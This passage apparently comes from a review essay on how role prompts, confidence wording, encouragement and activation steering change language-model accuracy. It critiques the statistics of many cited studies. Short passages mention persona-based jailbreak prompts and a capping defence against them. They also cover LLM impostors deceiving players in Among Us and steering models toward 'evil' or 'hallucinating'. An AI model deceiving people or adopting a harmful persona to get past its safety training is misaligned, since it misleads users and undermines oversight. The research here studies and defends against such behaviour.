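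Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to be for Qwen2.5 7B, whose baseline elsewhere in the paper is 71.7%. If 10% of the questions were answered correctly in only one of the two conditions being compared, the standard error of the difference would be 0.27 percentage points, so chance variation across questions can't explain the drop. Unreadable answers can't explain it either, because Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D. But this method doesn't let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

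The loss varied greatly between models. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent. The two R1-Distill models learned to reason at length by training on examples produced by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
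| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B's 22-point loss looks more like a problem with choosing answer letters than a lack of knowledge. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing but which a model could easily score by always choosing the same letter. Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" role for these questions, and with the same role the model scored 68.0% on MMLU's "Other" subjects. The model also lost 4.4 points when they emptied its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text, so part of the 22-point loss may come from replacing those instructions.

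Expertise itself probably did not cause the harm, since all 12 roles were, on average, about as harmful as the matching experts. Hu and colleagues did not test 150 tokens of neutral text, so the harm from longer roles could be due to length alone.

The test of judged quality was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3 32B, graded the replies from 1 to 10. The long expert roles raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning (+0.40), extracting information from text (+0.65), and science and engineering (+0.60). They lowered scores for mathematics (−0.10), humanities (−0.20) and coding (−0.65). In one writing task, an email asking a supervisor for feedback, the reply written with the role gained a subject line and a numbered list of points, and the grade rose from 7 to 9.

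This half of the result is much less certain than the loss on MMLU because each category has only ten questions. If the margins the paper prints with each score are standard errors, Qwen2.5 7B's gain in science and engineering is only 1.4 standard errors. The clearest gain, Llama 3.1 8B's in extraction, from 5.55 to 7.20, would be about 2.7. Mistral 7B got worse in all eight categories, including writing and extraction, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

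Assigning a long "safety monitor" role also increased refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79 requests.

### How a role can do both

MMLU measures only whether the model ranks the right letter highest. A judge also sees structure, tone and detail, and a role can improve all of these without making the facts more accurate.

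Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, graded these qualities separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. With a role chosen to suit each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while the score for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01, and the average over six qualities barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles helped slightly on requests for advice, mainly about medicine and psychology, and did more harm on requests to explain a concept. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged accuracy without comparing the answers to an answer key.

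The answers with roles were also longer, and judges can mistake length for quality. Hu and colleagues found this in their own work. When Mistral 7B graded its own answers one at a time, it rated the version with the mathematics role higher in 68 of 100 cases. But the outside judge scored the model's mathematics answers 2.95 points lower with that role than without it. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, the model correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but with the role it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

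Hu and colleagues then built a system, PRISM, that uses roles only where they seem to help. The model writes its own practice questions and answers each one with and without a role. It then compares the two answers in both orders and keeps the one written with the role only if it wins both times. A small add-on to the network learns to imitate the winning answers, and a switch turns it on or off for each new question.

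With PRISM, Qwen2.5 7B's MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76, a gain of about one standard error, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. Little change was expected on MMLU, because the switch left the add-on off for about 94% of those questions. People can get much the same protection by hand if they use roles when style matters and omit them from factual questions.

### Stated confidence, calibration and accuracy

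A prompt that makes a model sound more or less sure can change its stated confidence, its calibration or its accuracy. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the share of answers that are right. The table shows an invented example with 100 questions.

| Prompt | Stated confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
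| Plain | 90% every time | 70 | 20 pp |
| "Be confident" | 99% every time | 70 | 29 pp |
| "Be cautious" | 70% every time | 70 | 0 pp |
| One that improves reasoning | 90% every time | 75 | 15 pp |

The cautious prompt makes the model perfectly calibrated but no more accurate. Its stated confidence is still not very useful, because a user who sees 70% every time can't tell which answers to check. Suppose instead that the model states 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% for the other 40, of which 13 are right. Its accuracy is still 70% and its calibration is still perfect, but the user can now find 27 of the 30 mistakes by checking the 40 low-confidence answers.

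Prompts can achieve some of this. In *SteerConf*, by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 counted objects and stated its confidence in each answer. With an ordinary prompt, it often stated 100%, but only about half of those answers were right. The researchers then told it to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". Lower numbers alone show only that the model followed the instruction, but it also did fairly well at lowering them where its answers were less reliable. Answers at 100% were now right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% were right about 10% of the time.

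The full SteerConf method asks each question with five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by the share of answers that agree and by a steadiness factor, 1/(1 + standard deviation/average), which is lower when the confidences vary more. For example, if the five confidences are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the average is 80% and the steadiness factor is 0.85. If four of the five answers agree, the final confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 54%.

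In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a possible reason why a model's stated confidence can fail to match its accuracy. They examined activations in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction in the activations predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted its stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other.

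Steering the activations along the confidence direction changed how confident the models said they were. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45.3% without steering, 85.8% with strong upward steering and 18.2% with strong downward steering. In this experiment the model rated its chances without solving the problems, so steering could not change its accuracy. When models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same reply, stronger steering reduced accuracy. Miao and Ungar therefore let the model solve the problem without steering and steer its confidence in a separate run.

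Better calibration after steering may have little to do with the concept behind the direction. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares steering Llama 3.3 70B along a direction for ambiguity with steering it along 20 random directions. Neither had much effect on calibration, and the ambiguity direction beat most of the random ones only in some settings. When the researchers used the directions in training instead, the ambiguity direction improved calibration more than the random ones did, but the random ones improved it too, so ambiguity explains only part of the improvement.

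### Certainty and doubt before the answer

A prompt can also express confidence in the words that lead into the answer. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put 50 phrases such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's" after trivia questions and had the model continue. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, answered an average of 47% of questions correctly after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty.

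On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, davinci scored 63% with no added phrase, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 42% after "I'm certain it's". The doubtful phrase lowered accuracy, though by less than the certain one. "Online says it's" reached 66%, but that is only six more right answers out of 200 than with no phrase, and it was one of 50 phrases tested.

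Much of the loss of accuracy came from verbs that presuppose a fact, as in "We realize it's". On questions about capital cities, that phrase gave 14% accuracy, while many others gave 100%. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto also searched a widely used collection of training text and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of doubt tended to occur in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. If this pattern explains the results, "I think it's" works because it resembles the start of an answer, not because it expresses humility.

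GPT-4 was less sensitive, with 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after strong assertions. A chat model normally writes its own opening words, so the effect may be smaller still in everyday use.

### Encouragement and criticism

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tried to change the confidence of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna through prompts. They wrote six encouraging sentences, six provocative ones ("Show me the right answer.") and six critical ones ("I'll be angry if you make more mistakes.").

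On nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 56.6% to 60.0% with encouragement, 58.4% with provocation and 58.5% with criticism. Much of the gain came from one task, in which the model must track seven objects as people swap them. Its score on that task rose from 20.4% to 33.4%, 41.0% and 36.3% respectively. Across the other eight tasks, encouragement still raised the average by 2.2 percentage points, while criticism raised it by 0.1 and provocation lowered it by 0.6.

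On the tracking task, Llama 2's baseline was 2.4%, far below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options, so most of its replies probably contained no readable choice. With the added sentences it scored between 11.6% and 14.5%, which suggests that its answers became readable but were only roughly as accurate as guessing.

The encouragement result for GPT-3.5 is harder to dismiss because performance improved on all nine tasks. But Chen, Peng and colleagues did not test neutral sentences, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

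GPT-3.5 was also asked to rate its own ability. Encouragement raised the ratings fairly steadily, while the effect of provocation and criticism varied from sentence to sentence. The pattern was the same for easy and hard tasks, so the ratings reflected the praise or criticism rather than the model's real chance of success. The critical sentence that lowered the ratings most was also among the worst for accuracy, but one sentence is weak evidence that low confidence causes mistakes.

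### From "be careful" to more tokens

Asking a model to be careful can change how it approaches a problem, though it can't give the model new knowledge. The model may split the problem into smaller steps, check a result, or go back and try another method. This takes tokens, and each one gives the network another round of computation. The text already written serves as a record of intermediate results.

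Telling a model to check its work does not guarantee that it will. The long mathematics role in Hu and colleagues' study includes an instruction to double-check every calculation and ends with "Accuracy is your highest value." With the matching role, Mistral 7B's mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10, and the dice problem is one of those it got wrong. The test has only ten mathematics questions, but the fall is about three standard errors.

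Researchers can also bypass the instruction and control the amount of reasoning directly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 2025 with s1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often made the model re-examine its answer. Its score on AIME'24 rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more of the 30 problems, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

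Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found in 2025 that steering could also make small reasoning models express uncertainty or backtrack more or less often. More backtracking changes a model's manner, but it improves accuracy only if the model abandons more wrong paths than right ones.

Longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse, a problem researchers call overthinking. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave reasoning models simple counting problems padded with irrelevant details. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned, because the details distracted them. A careful manner should therefore help most on problems with many steps and least on questions the model can answer at once.

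The R1-Distill models in Hu and colleagues' study may have improved in the same way, even though they weren't asked to be careful. R1-Distill-Llama 8B scored 5.35 on MT-Bench's reasoning questions without a role, 6.35 with the matching expert role, and 6.24 on average across all 12 roles. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long added text triggers the reasoning habits these models learned in training. Counting the tokens in each reply would test that idea.

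### Comparison at an equal token budget

If a careful model writes more, the baseline needs the same number of tokens for a fair comparison. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions in a test, never solves 10%, and has a 70% chance of solving each of the remaining 20%. With a plain prompt, it scores 70% + 20% × 0.7 = 84.0%, using 200 tokens per question. With "Be careful", it scores 85.7%, using 600 tokens per question.

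For the same 600 tokens, the model can answer each question three times with the plain prompt, and the tester can take the majority answer. On an uncertain question, the chance that at least two of the three answers are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The score is then 70% + 20% × 0.784 = 85.7%, and the advantage of carefulness has disappeared.

The instruction would still be useful to someone who wants a better answer and doesn't mind the extra computation. But the benefit comes from that computation, which other methods can also provide.

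Voting can't help with questions that the model never solves, whereas a longer chain of reasoning sometimes can. The tester should therefore also try a single long reply, for example by asking for about 600 tokens of working without mentioning care. The most informative method is to run both prompts at several lengths and plot accuracy against tokens. If accuracy is higher with the careful prompt at every length, that prompt helps the model use its tokens better, but if the two curves coincide, it only makes the replies longer.

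Two conditions with the same token limit can still use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, replies to the plain prompt might use 200 tokens and replies to the careful one 600. With a limit of 400, the software might cut off the careful replies before they reach an answer. A study should report how many tokens each condition used, including any hidden reasoning, and how many replies hit the limit.

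The same standard applies to methods that ask a question several times. SteerConf uses five answers per question, so its accuracy should be compared with that of a majority vote over five plain answers.

### Older models and current ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The newest models in the experiments with certainty phrases and encouragement are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The experiments on expert roles cover GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

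The closest evidence on roles in newer commercial models is the *Brittlebench* comparison, in which a persona affected Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 no more than some neutral changes to the prompt did. However, GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning in that comparison. The R1-Distill models do reason at length, but Hu and colleagues' MMLU method compares the probabilities of the answer letters before any reasoning begins, so these models' large losses on that test are a poor guide to how a reasoning model would do in normal use.

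The studies of longer reasoning used early reasoning models and controlled the length or the backtracking directly instead of asking for care. Current reasoning models already check much of their work and adjust the length of their reasoning, and many have an effort setting that controls this. Telling such a model to "be careful" may have little effect, or it may act as a second effort setting. A tester could find out by keeping the effort setting fixed and counting the reasoning tokens with and without the instruction.

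## Steering a model's activations toward a trait

An instruction such as "Be careful" adds words to the prompt, and those words can have effects unrelated to the trait. Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. This avoids the problem, but the researcher has to choose where to intervene and how strongly, and both choices affect the model's accuracy.

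### From contrasting answers to a direction

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered three open models toward seven traits, including humour, optimism and evil. Their method is a common one and has four steps:

1. Write system prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite. For humour, one prompt told the model to use jokes, puns and playful language, while the opposite prompts asked it to be serious.
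2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model grades the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or barely show the trait.
3. Run the remaining answers through the model again and record its activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Average these lists over the answers that show the trait, and separately over those that show the opposite.
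4. Subtract the opposite's average from the trait's average.

The result is a direction, v:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations with the opposite

To steer the model, the software replaces each token's activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. The strength α sets how far the activations move, and a negative α moves them toward the opposite trait. Suppose h had only two numbers, and its average was (3, 1) for humorous answers and (1, 2) for serious ones. Then v, the difference between the averages, would be (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 would add (1, −0.5) to every token's activations.

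The direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the humorous answers are also shorter, steering toward humour may shorten the model's replies as well.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers because the directions are scaled differently. Wu and Henriksson add the raw difference with a strength of 2, while Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, first scale each direction to length one and use strengths from 4 to 12. The best layer also varies between models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried every layer of two models and found that steering worked best at layers 26 to 29 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and around layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B.

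### Neurons, attention heads and caps

Some methods change only part of a layer. Chen and colleagues' method, described earlier, boosts or suppresses single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the layer's calculation. It boosts a neuron by adding a fixed amount to its activation.

Other methods act on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Inference-Time Intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds heads whose activations differ between true and false statements and shifts the activations of only those heads.

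A third group of methods checks each token before changing it. They measure the token's projection, which is how far its activations already lie along the trait direction, and leave the token alone if the projection is high enough. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call their version activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and a token's projection is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing.

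Herbster and colleagues use two related methods. Both train a simple classifier on, for example, honest and dishonest answers, and intervene only if a token's projection falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. Mirror steering reflects the token across the boundary, so with a boundary at 4, a projection of 3 becomes 5. Higher strengths push it further, and at the strength of 4 that they chose for honesty, it would become 11. Target steering moves every such token to the same point, however far it was from the boundary. At the chosen strength of 36, that point is 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. (The standard deviation is that of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens.)

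### How strength affects accuracy

For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that restored the most of the trait in a model with a malicious system prompt while keeping the text coherent. They then measured the effect on MMLU. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent.

| Method | Steered toward honesty | Steered toward compassion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 |
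| Adding a fixed vector | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target steering | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror steering | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Target steering toward honesty lowered one model's MMLU accuracy by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary tokens, such as those in MMLU questions, tend to fall on the dishonest side of that model's boundary, so the method moves them even though they need no correction. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same method changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points. The loss therefore seems to come from a badly placed boundary in the first model, and probably not from honesty itself.

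Mirror steering kept the most accuracy, but it also changed the trait least on Llama 3.3 70B. Honesty scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 24 to 62 with mirror steering, 75 with the fixed vector and 77 with target steering. Some of mirror steering's advantage on MMLU may therefore come from its smaller effect on the trait. A fair comparison would set all three methods to produce the same honesty score and then compare accuracy. For compassion on Qwen3.6-27B, however, mirror steering raised the trait score to 78, against 71 for the fixed vector, and still lost less accuracy.

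Steering with a fixed vector can destroy a model's abilities as the strength increases. In the compassion experiment, Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, at the highest strengths. Herbster and colleagues also steered the model away from toxicity and had a judge compare its replies with those of the unsteered model, where equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The steered model's win rate with the fixed vector was 37% at a strength of 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. With mirror steering, it stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength tested.

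Readable text doesn't reliably show that a model has kept its abilities. The settings that lowered MMLU scores by 13 and 16 points still produced answers with coherence scores of 89 and 87 out of 100, compared with 95 for the well-behaved model without steering. Bhandari and colleagues also used fluency to choose their steering strengths. Researchers who choose strengths this way need a separate test of accuracy.

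A loss of ability can look like a success. In the game Among Us, impostors win by deceiving the other players. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B impostors toward honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But target steering toward honesty lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of those impostors may have lost because they played badly. The 80% win rate with mirror steering is more reliable evidence that honesty made the difference.

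### Capping the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual role as an AI assistant. To find it, Lu and colleagues had models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a bard, a consultant and a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. Capping activations along this axis keeps the model from drifting too far toward the characters' end.

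Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by nearly 60% on prompts that try to obtain such answers by assigning the model a harmful persona. At the same settings, reported scores did not fall on four capability tests, IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench (a test of emotional intelligence). Some settings raised scores slightly.

This is one of the better results for steering, but Lu and colleagues chose the settings by trying many combinations of layers and thresholds on the same tests. Because they chose partly for high scores, they could easily have missed a small loss, and the slight gains could be chance. They also compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one test could hide a loss on another.

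The sizes of the tests also limit the claim. The researchers used 541 questions from IFEval, 1,000 from GSM8K and 1,400 from MMLU-Pro. If capping changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the tests could reliably detect only losses of at least 3.8 percentage points on IFEval, 2.8 on GSM8K and 2.4 on MMLU-Pro. Running the chosen setting once on new questions would remove the selection problem, and a larger test could detect smaller losses.

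Changing the software affected scores by a similar amount. When Lu and colleagues later moved a related experiment to a faster program for running models, scores on the tests were consistently 2% to 3% lower. This is another reason to run the baseline through the steering code.

### Three small gains and a large loss

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* reports that steering raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers extracted directions for eight problem-solving roles, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. They measured each role's activity in every part of an answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. They then based the steering plan on the five paragraph-level measurements with the most weight in the prediction. For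 example, the plan included strengthening the interpreter role in the opening paragraph.

Each model answered only 504 questions with and without steering. If steering changed whether the answer was correct on 20% of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be 2.0 pp, and the three gains would be 0.4, 1.1 and 2.2 standard errors. Even the largest would not be significant after a correction for testing four models. The harm to Phi-4-reasoning is much better established, since its loss of 14.5 points would be more than six standard errors even if that share were 30%.

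The steering settings may explain that harm. The researchers chose the layer and strength for each model in an earlier phase of the project with different personas. Phi-4-reasoning received the highest strength, 2.5, and the model with the largest gain received the lowest, 0.5. This is only a clue, because the directions have different lengths in different models, but varying the strength for Phi-4-reasoning would be an easy check. Replies were also limited to 3,072 tokens, and steering could have caused more of them to be cut off. In one example, steering toward the arbiter made a model stop reasoning earlier, so a comparison should also account for the number of tokens used.

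Wu and Henriksson had models write answers to ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 graded the answers against the official marking guides, and the grades were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Steering toward the seven traits shifted Qwen3 4B's average grade by 0.172 on average, ignoring whether each shift was up or down, and Qwen3 32B's by only 0.021.

Even if steering has no effect, chance shifts grades a little, so the average size of the shifts, ignoring direction, will be above zero. With 100 answers per condition, if grades for the same question typically varied by 0.2, chance alone would produce an average shift of about 0.023. Qwen3 32B's average shift of 0.021 is therefore consistent with no effect, and none of its individual effects was statistically significant. For Qwen3 4B, 13 of the 14 trait settings had significant effects. The smaller model may be more fragile,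 but steering may also have been stronger relative to its usual activations, because both models received the same steering strength with no adjustment for activation size.

The size of the shift also depended on the type of question. Qwen3 4B's grades shifted by an average of 0.261 in English and 0.070 in science. An essay leaves more room for a trait to affect the content than a question about how substances cross a cell membrane does.

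### When opposite traits have the same effect

Steering makes it easy to compare a trait with its opposite, because the researcher only has to reverse the steering direction. An effect that appears in both directions suggests that steering disturbed the network generally or changed the format of the answers.

A simple calculation separates this shared effect from the effect of the trait. Let H be the change in score with the high trait and L the change with the low one:

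shared part = (H + L)/2

trait part = (H − L)/2

This assumes that both directions disturb the model equally, which is only roughly true.

Bhandari and colleagues found small changes in accuracy when they steered Llama 3 8B toward high and low levels of each Big Five trait and tested it on MMLU questions from 11 subjects. High extraversion lowered accuracy by 1.84 percentage points (pp) and low extraversion by 0.92 pp. The shared part, which is the average of the two changes, is −1.38 pp, and the trait part, which is half the difference between them, is −0.46 pp. High openness changed accuracy by +0.45 pp and low openness by −2.21 pp, giving a larger trait part of +1.33 pp. Averaged over all ten settings, accuracy fell by 0.9 pp.

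These changes have no error bars. The results on a second test, ARC-Challenge, are less informative than they seem. Scores changed by −6 to +2 pp, and the paper reports using 500 questions. But all 11 scores, including the baseline, are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 questions. If there were only 50, the largest loss was three questions.

Wu and Henriksson found both patterns in the same study. Steering Qwen3 4B toward the opposite of any of the seven traits lowered the quality of its written answers. Even steering toward "factual" or "serious" was among the most harmful. The steered models made up evidence, contradicted themselves and included planning notes in their answers. Wu and Henriksson conclude that trait directions often act as perturbations rather than style controls.

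When the models graded answers instead, opposite traits tended to have opposite effects. Steering toward evil made them stricter, and steering toward good made them more lenient. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave grades 0.142 higher when steered toward "hallucinating" and 0.101 lower when steered toward "factual". The shift common to both directions is about 0.02 and the shift that depends on the trait is about 0.12, so here the trait accounts for most of the change.

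### The Big Five experiment

Chen and colleagues published the strongest claim that a steered personality changes what a model can do. All ten of their high and low settings raised average IFEval scores, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points, and lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard.

On IFEval, every setting gained at least 10.9 pp, so the shared part of the gain is at least that large for each trait. The gains all fall within a 4.2 pp range, so a trait's high and low settings can differ by at most that much, and the trait part is at most 2.1 pp in either direction. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which personality the steering was meant to produce.

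A format effect could explain the rise in IFEval scores. IFEval checks features such as length, punctuation and required phrases, and the four unsteered models scored only 34% to 48%. If their replies often broke these rules, perhaps by running too long, almost any steering that changed how replies ended could raise the score. Reading a sample of replies from each setting would test this inference.

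Steering toward low extraversion lowered the average score on BIG-Bench Hard from about 62% to 22%, which is close to what guessing would give because many of the tasks offer only a few options. Quiet people can still do logic puzzles, so a quiet persona seems unlikely to explain the drop. It seems more likely that the steering damaged the network or produced replies without a readable answer.

Chen and colleagues' best reply is that the high and low settings did not perform equally well. The table shows the high setting's average advantage over the low one across models and tests, and how often individual comparisons favored the same setting as the average.

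| Trait | Average gap, high minus low | Comparisons in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 pp | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 pp | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 pp | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 pp | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | −1.86 pp | 57.1% |

Gaps this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, so the direction of steering matters, at least for openness and extraversion. But personality may not be the reason, because the low settings may disturb the network more than the high ones.

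Chen and colleagues also compared the results with findings from psychology, where openness is associated with higher intelligence and anxiety with poorer concentration. The models matched the expected pattern in 14 of 19 comparisons. But for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, the models were expected to perform better at the high setting than the low one, which would also happen if the low setting impaired performance more. Neuroticism is the more useful test because the models were expected to perform better at the low setting. They did on average, but by the smallest margin of the five traits and in little more than half of the comparisons.

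Among the Qwen2.5 models, the effects on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effects on IFEval remained. These results give little reason to expect a steered personality to damage reasoning in a much larger model, though they don't rule it out.

### A routing method with up to ten attempts

No single personality was best on every test, so Chen and colleagues built a system, Dynamic Persona Routing, to choose one for each question. It finds the stored question with the most similar wording, giving rare words more weight. It then recommends every persona with which Llama 3 8B answered that question correctly.

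The paper reports large gains over the best fixed setting, including 10.31 percentage points on GPQA and 24.57 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. But it counts a new question as a success if any of the recommended personas answers it correctly. This can give the model up to ten attempts, with the answer key used to select a correct one, whereas the fixed setting gets only one. The 162 roles discussed in an earlier section produced an apparent gain in the same way.

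Suppose ten personas guess at random on GPQA's four-option questions. A given persona is right on both the earlier question and the new one with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is right on both is:

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48%

The system reportedly scored 52.27% on GPQA, answering 23 of 44 questions correctly. With so few questions, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing.

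Even with the extra attempts, the system scored lower than the best fixed setting on GSM8K (67.17% against 72.18%) and BIG-Bench Hard (62.06% against 63.40%). The best fixed scores equal Llama 3 8B's scores without steering, so steering did not improve performance on either test.

In a fair test, the researchers would choose one persona before seeing the answer and let the model respond once. To find out whether using different personas helps, they could also compare ten steered answers with ten unsteered answers sampled at random, counting each set as a success if any of its answers is right.

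### Random directions as a control

The matched control for steering is a random direction. The researcher draws several thousand random numbers, scales the resulting vector to the length of the trait vector, and adds it to the activations at the same layer and for the same tokens. If random directions lower accuracy as much as the trait direction does, the trait is not the cause of the drop.

One random direction isn't enough because it might be unusually harmful or harmless. With 20, the researcher can rank the trait's direction against them by how much damage each does. If the trait's direction and the random ones were equally harmful on average, the trait's direction would have a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of doing the most damage. For a method that steers neurons, the control is to boost and suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amounts.

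In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B toward behaviours such as thoroughness and initiative, and also in random directions. A judge scored the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. When steering toward one behaviour significantly changed another, the median change was 0.20 to 0.25. So at strengths that leave the text intact, the choice of direction matters far more than the fact that the activations were changed. The judge scored only behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering in a random direction would lower accuracy on a reasoning test.

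The ambiguity study in the previous section also steered with random directions, but it measured calibration, not accuracy. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, measurements along random directions predicted correct answers about as well as measurements along the eight roles, which suggests that the roles' meanings contributed little to the prediction. The researchers did not steer with random directions, so the small gains on MMLU-Pro may not depend on those meanings either. Chen and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues report no random control for their accuracy results.

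A random direction can be a weak control because it may disturb the model less than a trait direction of the same length. If each token's activations consist of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random push of length 10 moves the activations by only about 0.16 along any direction the network uses heavily. A trait direction comes from real text and probably overlaps with many of those directions. For a stricter control, a researcher can pool the trait answers and their opposites, randomly split them into two groups, and scale the difference between the groups' average activations to the trait direction's length. The resulting direction comes from the same text but has no consistent link to the trait.

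### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour often changes others. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, ranging from models that explained more and took more initiative to models that were brief. This matters for accuracy because a model that writes less may also do less of its reasoning in writing.

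Similar directions don't reliably have similar effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, a common check for unwanted overlap between two directions, can't predict this difference because its value is the same whichever trait is steered. The best version of the check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

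Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered text. They train a probe, r, to recognise a behaviour from the activations at a later layer, and a matrix, W, to predict the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. For a steering direction v, the forecast is:

predicted side effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩

W maps the push to its effect later in the network, and the probe measures how much of that effect lies along the direction for the other behaviour. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 50% to 58% of the time.

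The method is worse at predicting the size of a side effect. The average effect of earlier steering experiments on the same behaviour better predicted which effects would be largest. A probe for correct answers could extend the method to accuracy, but a direction that helps predict mistakes may not cause them. The forecast could help researchers choose which traits to test first, but they would still have to run the test to measure the size of any loss.

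## Training a trait into a model

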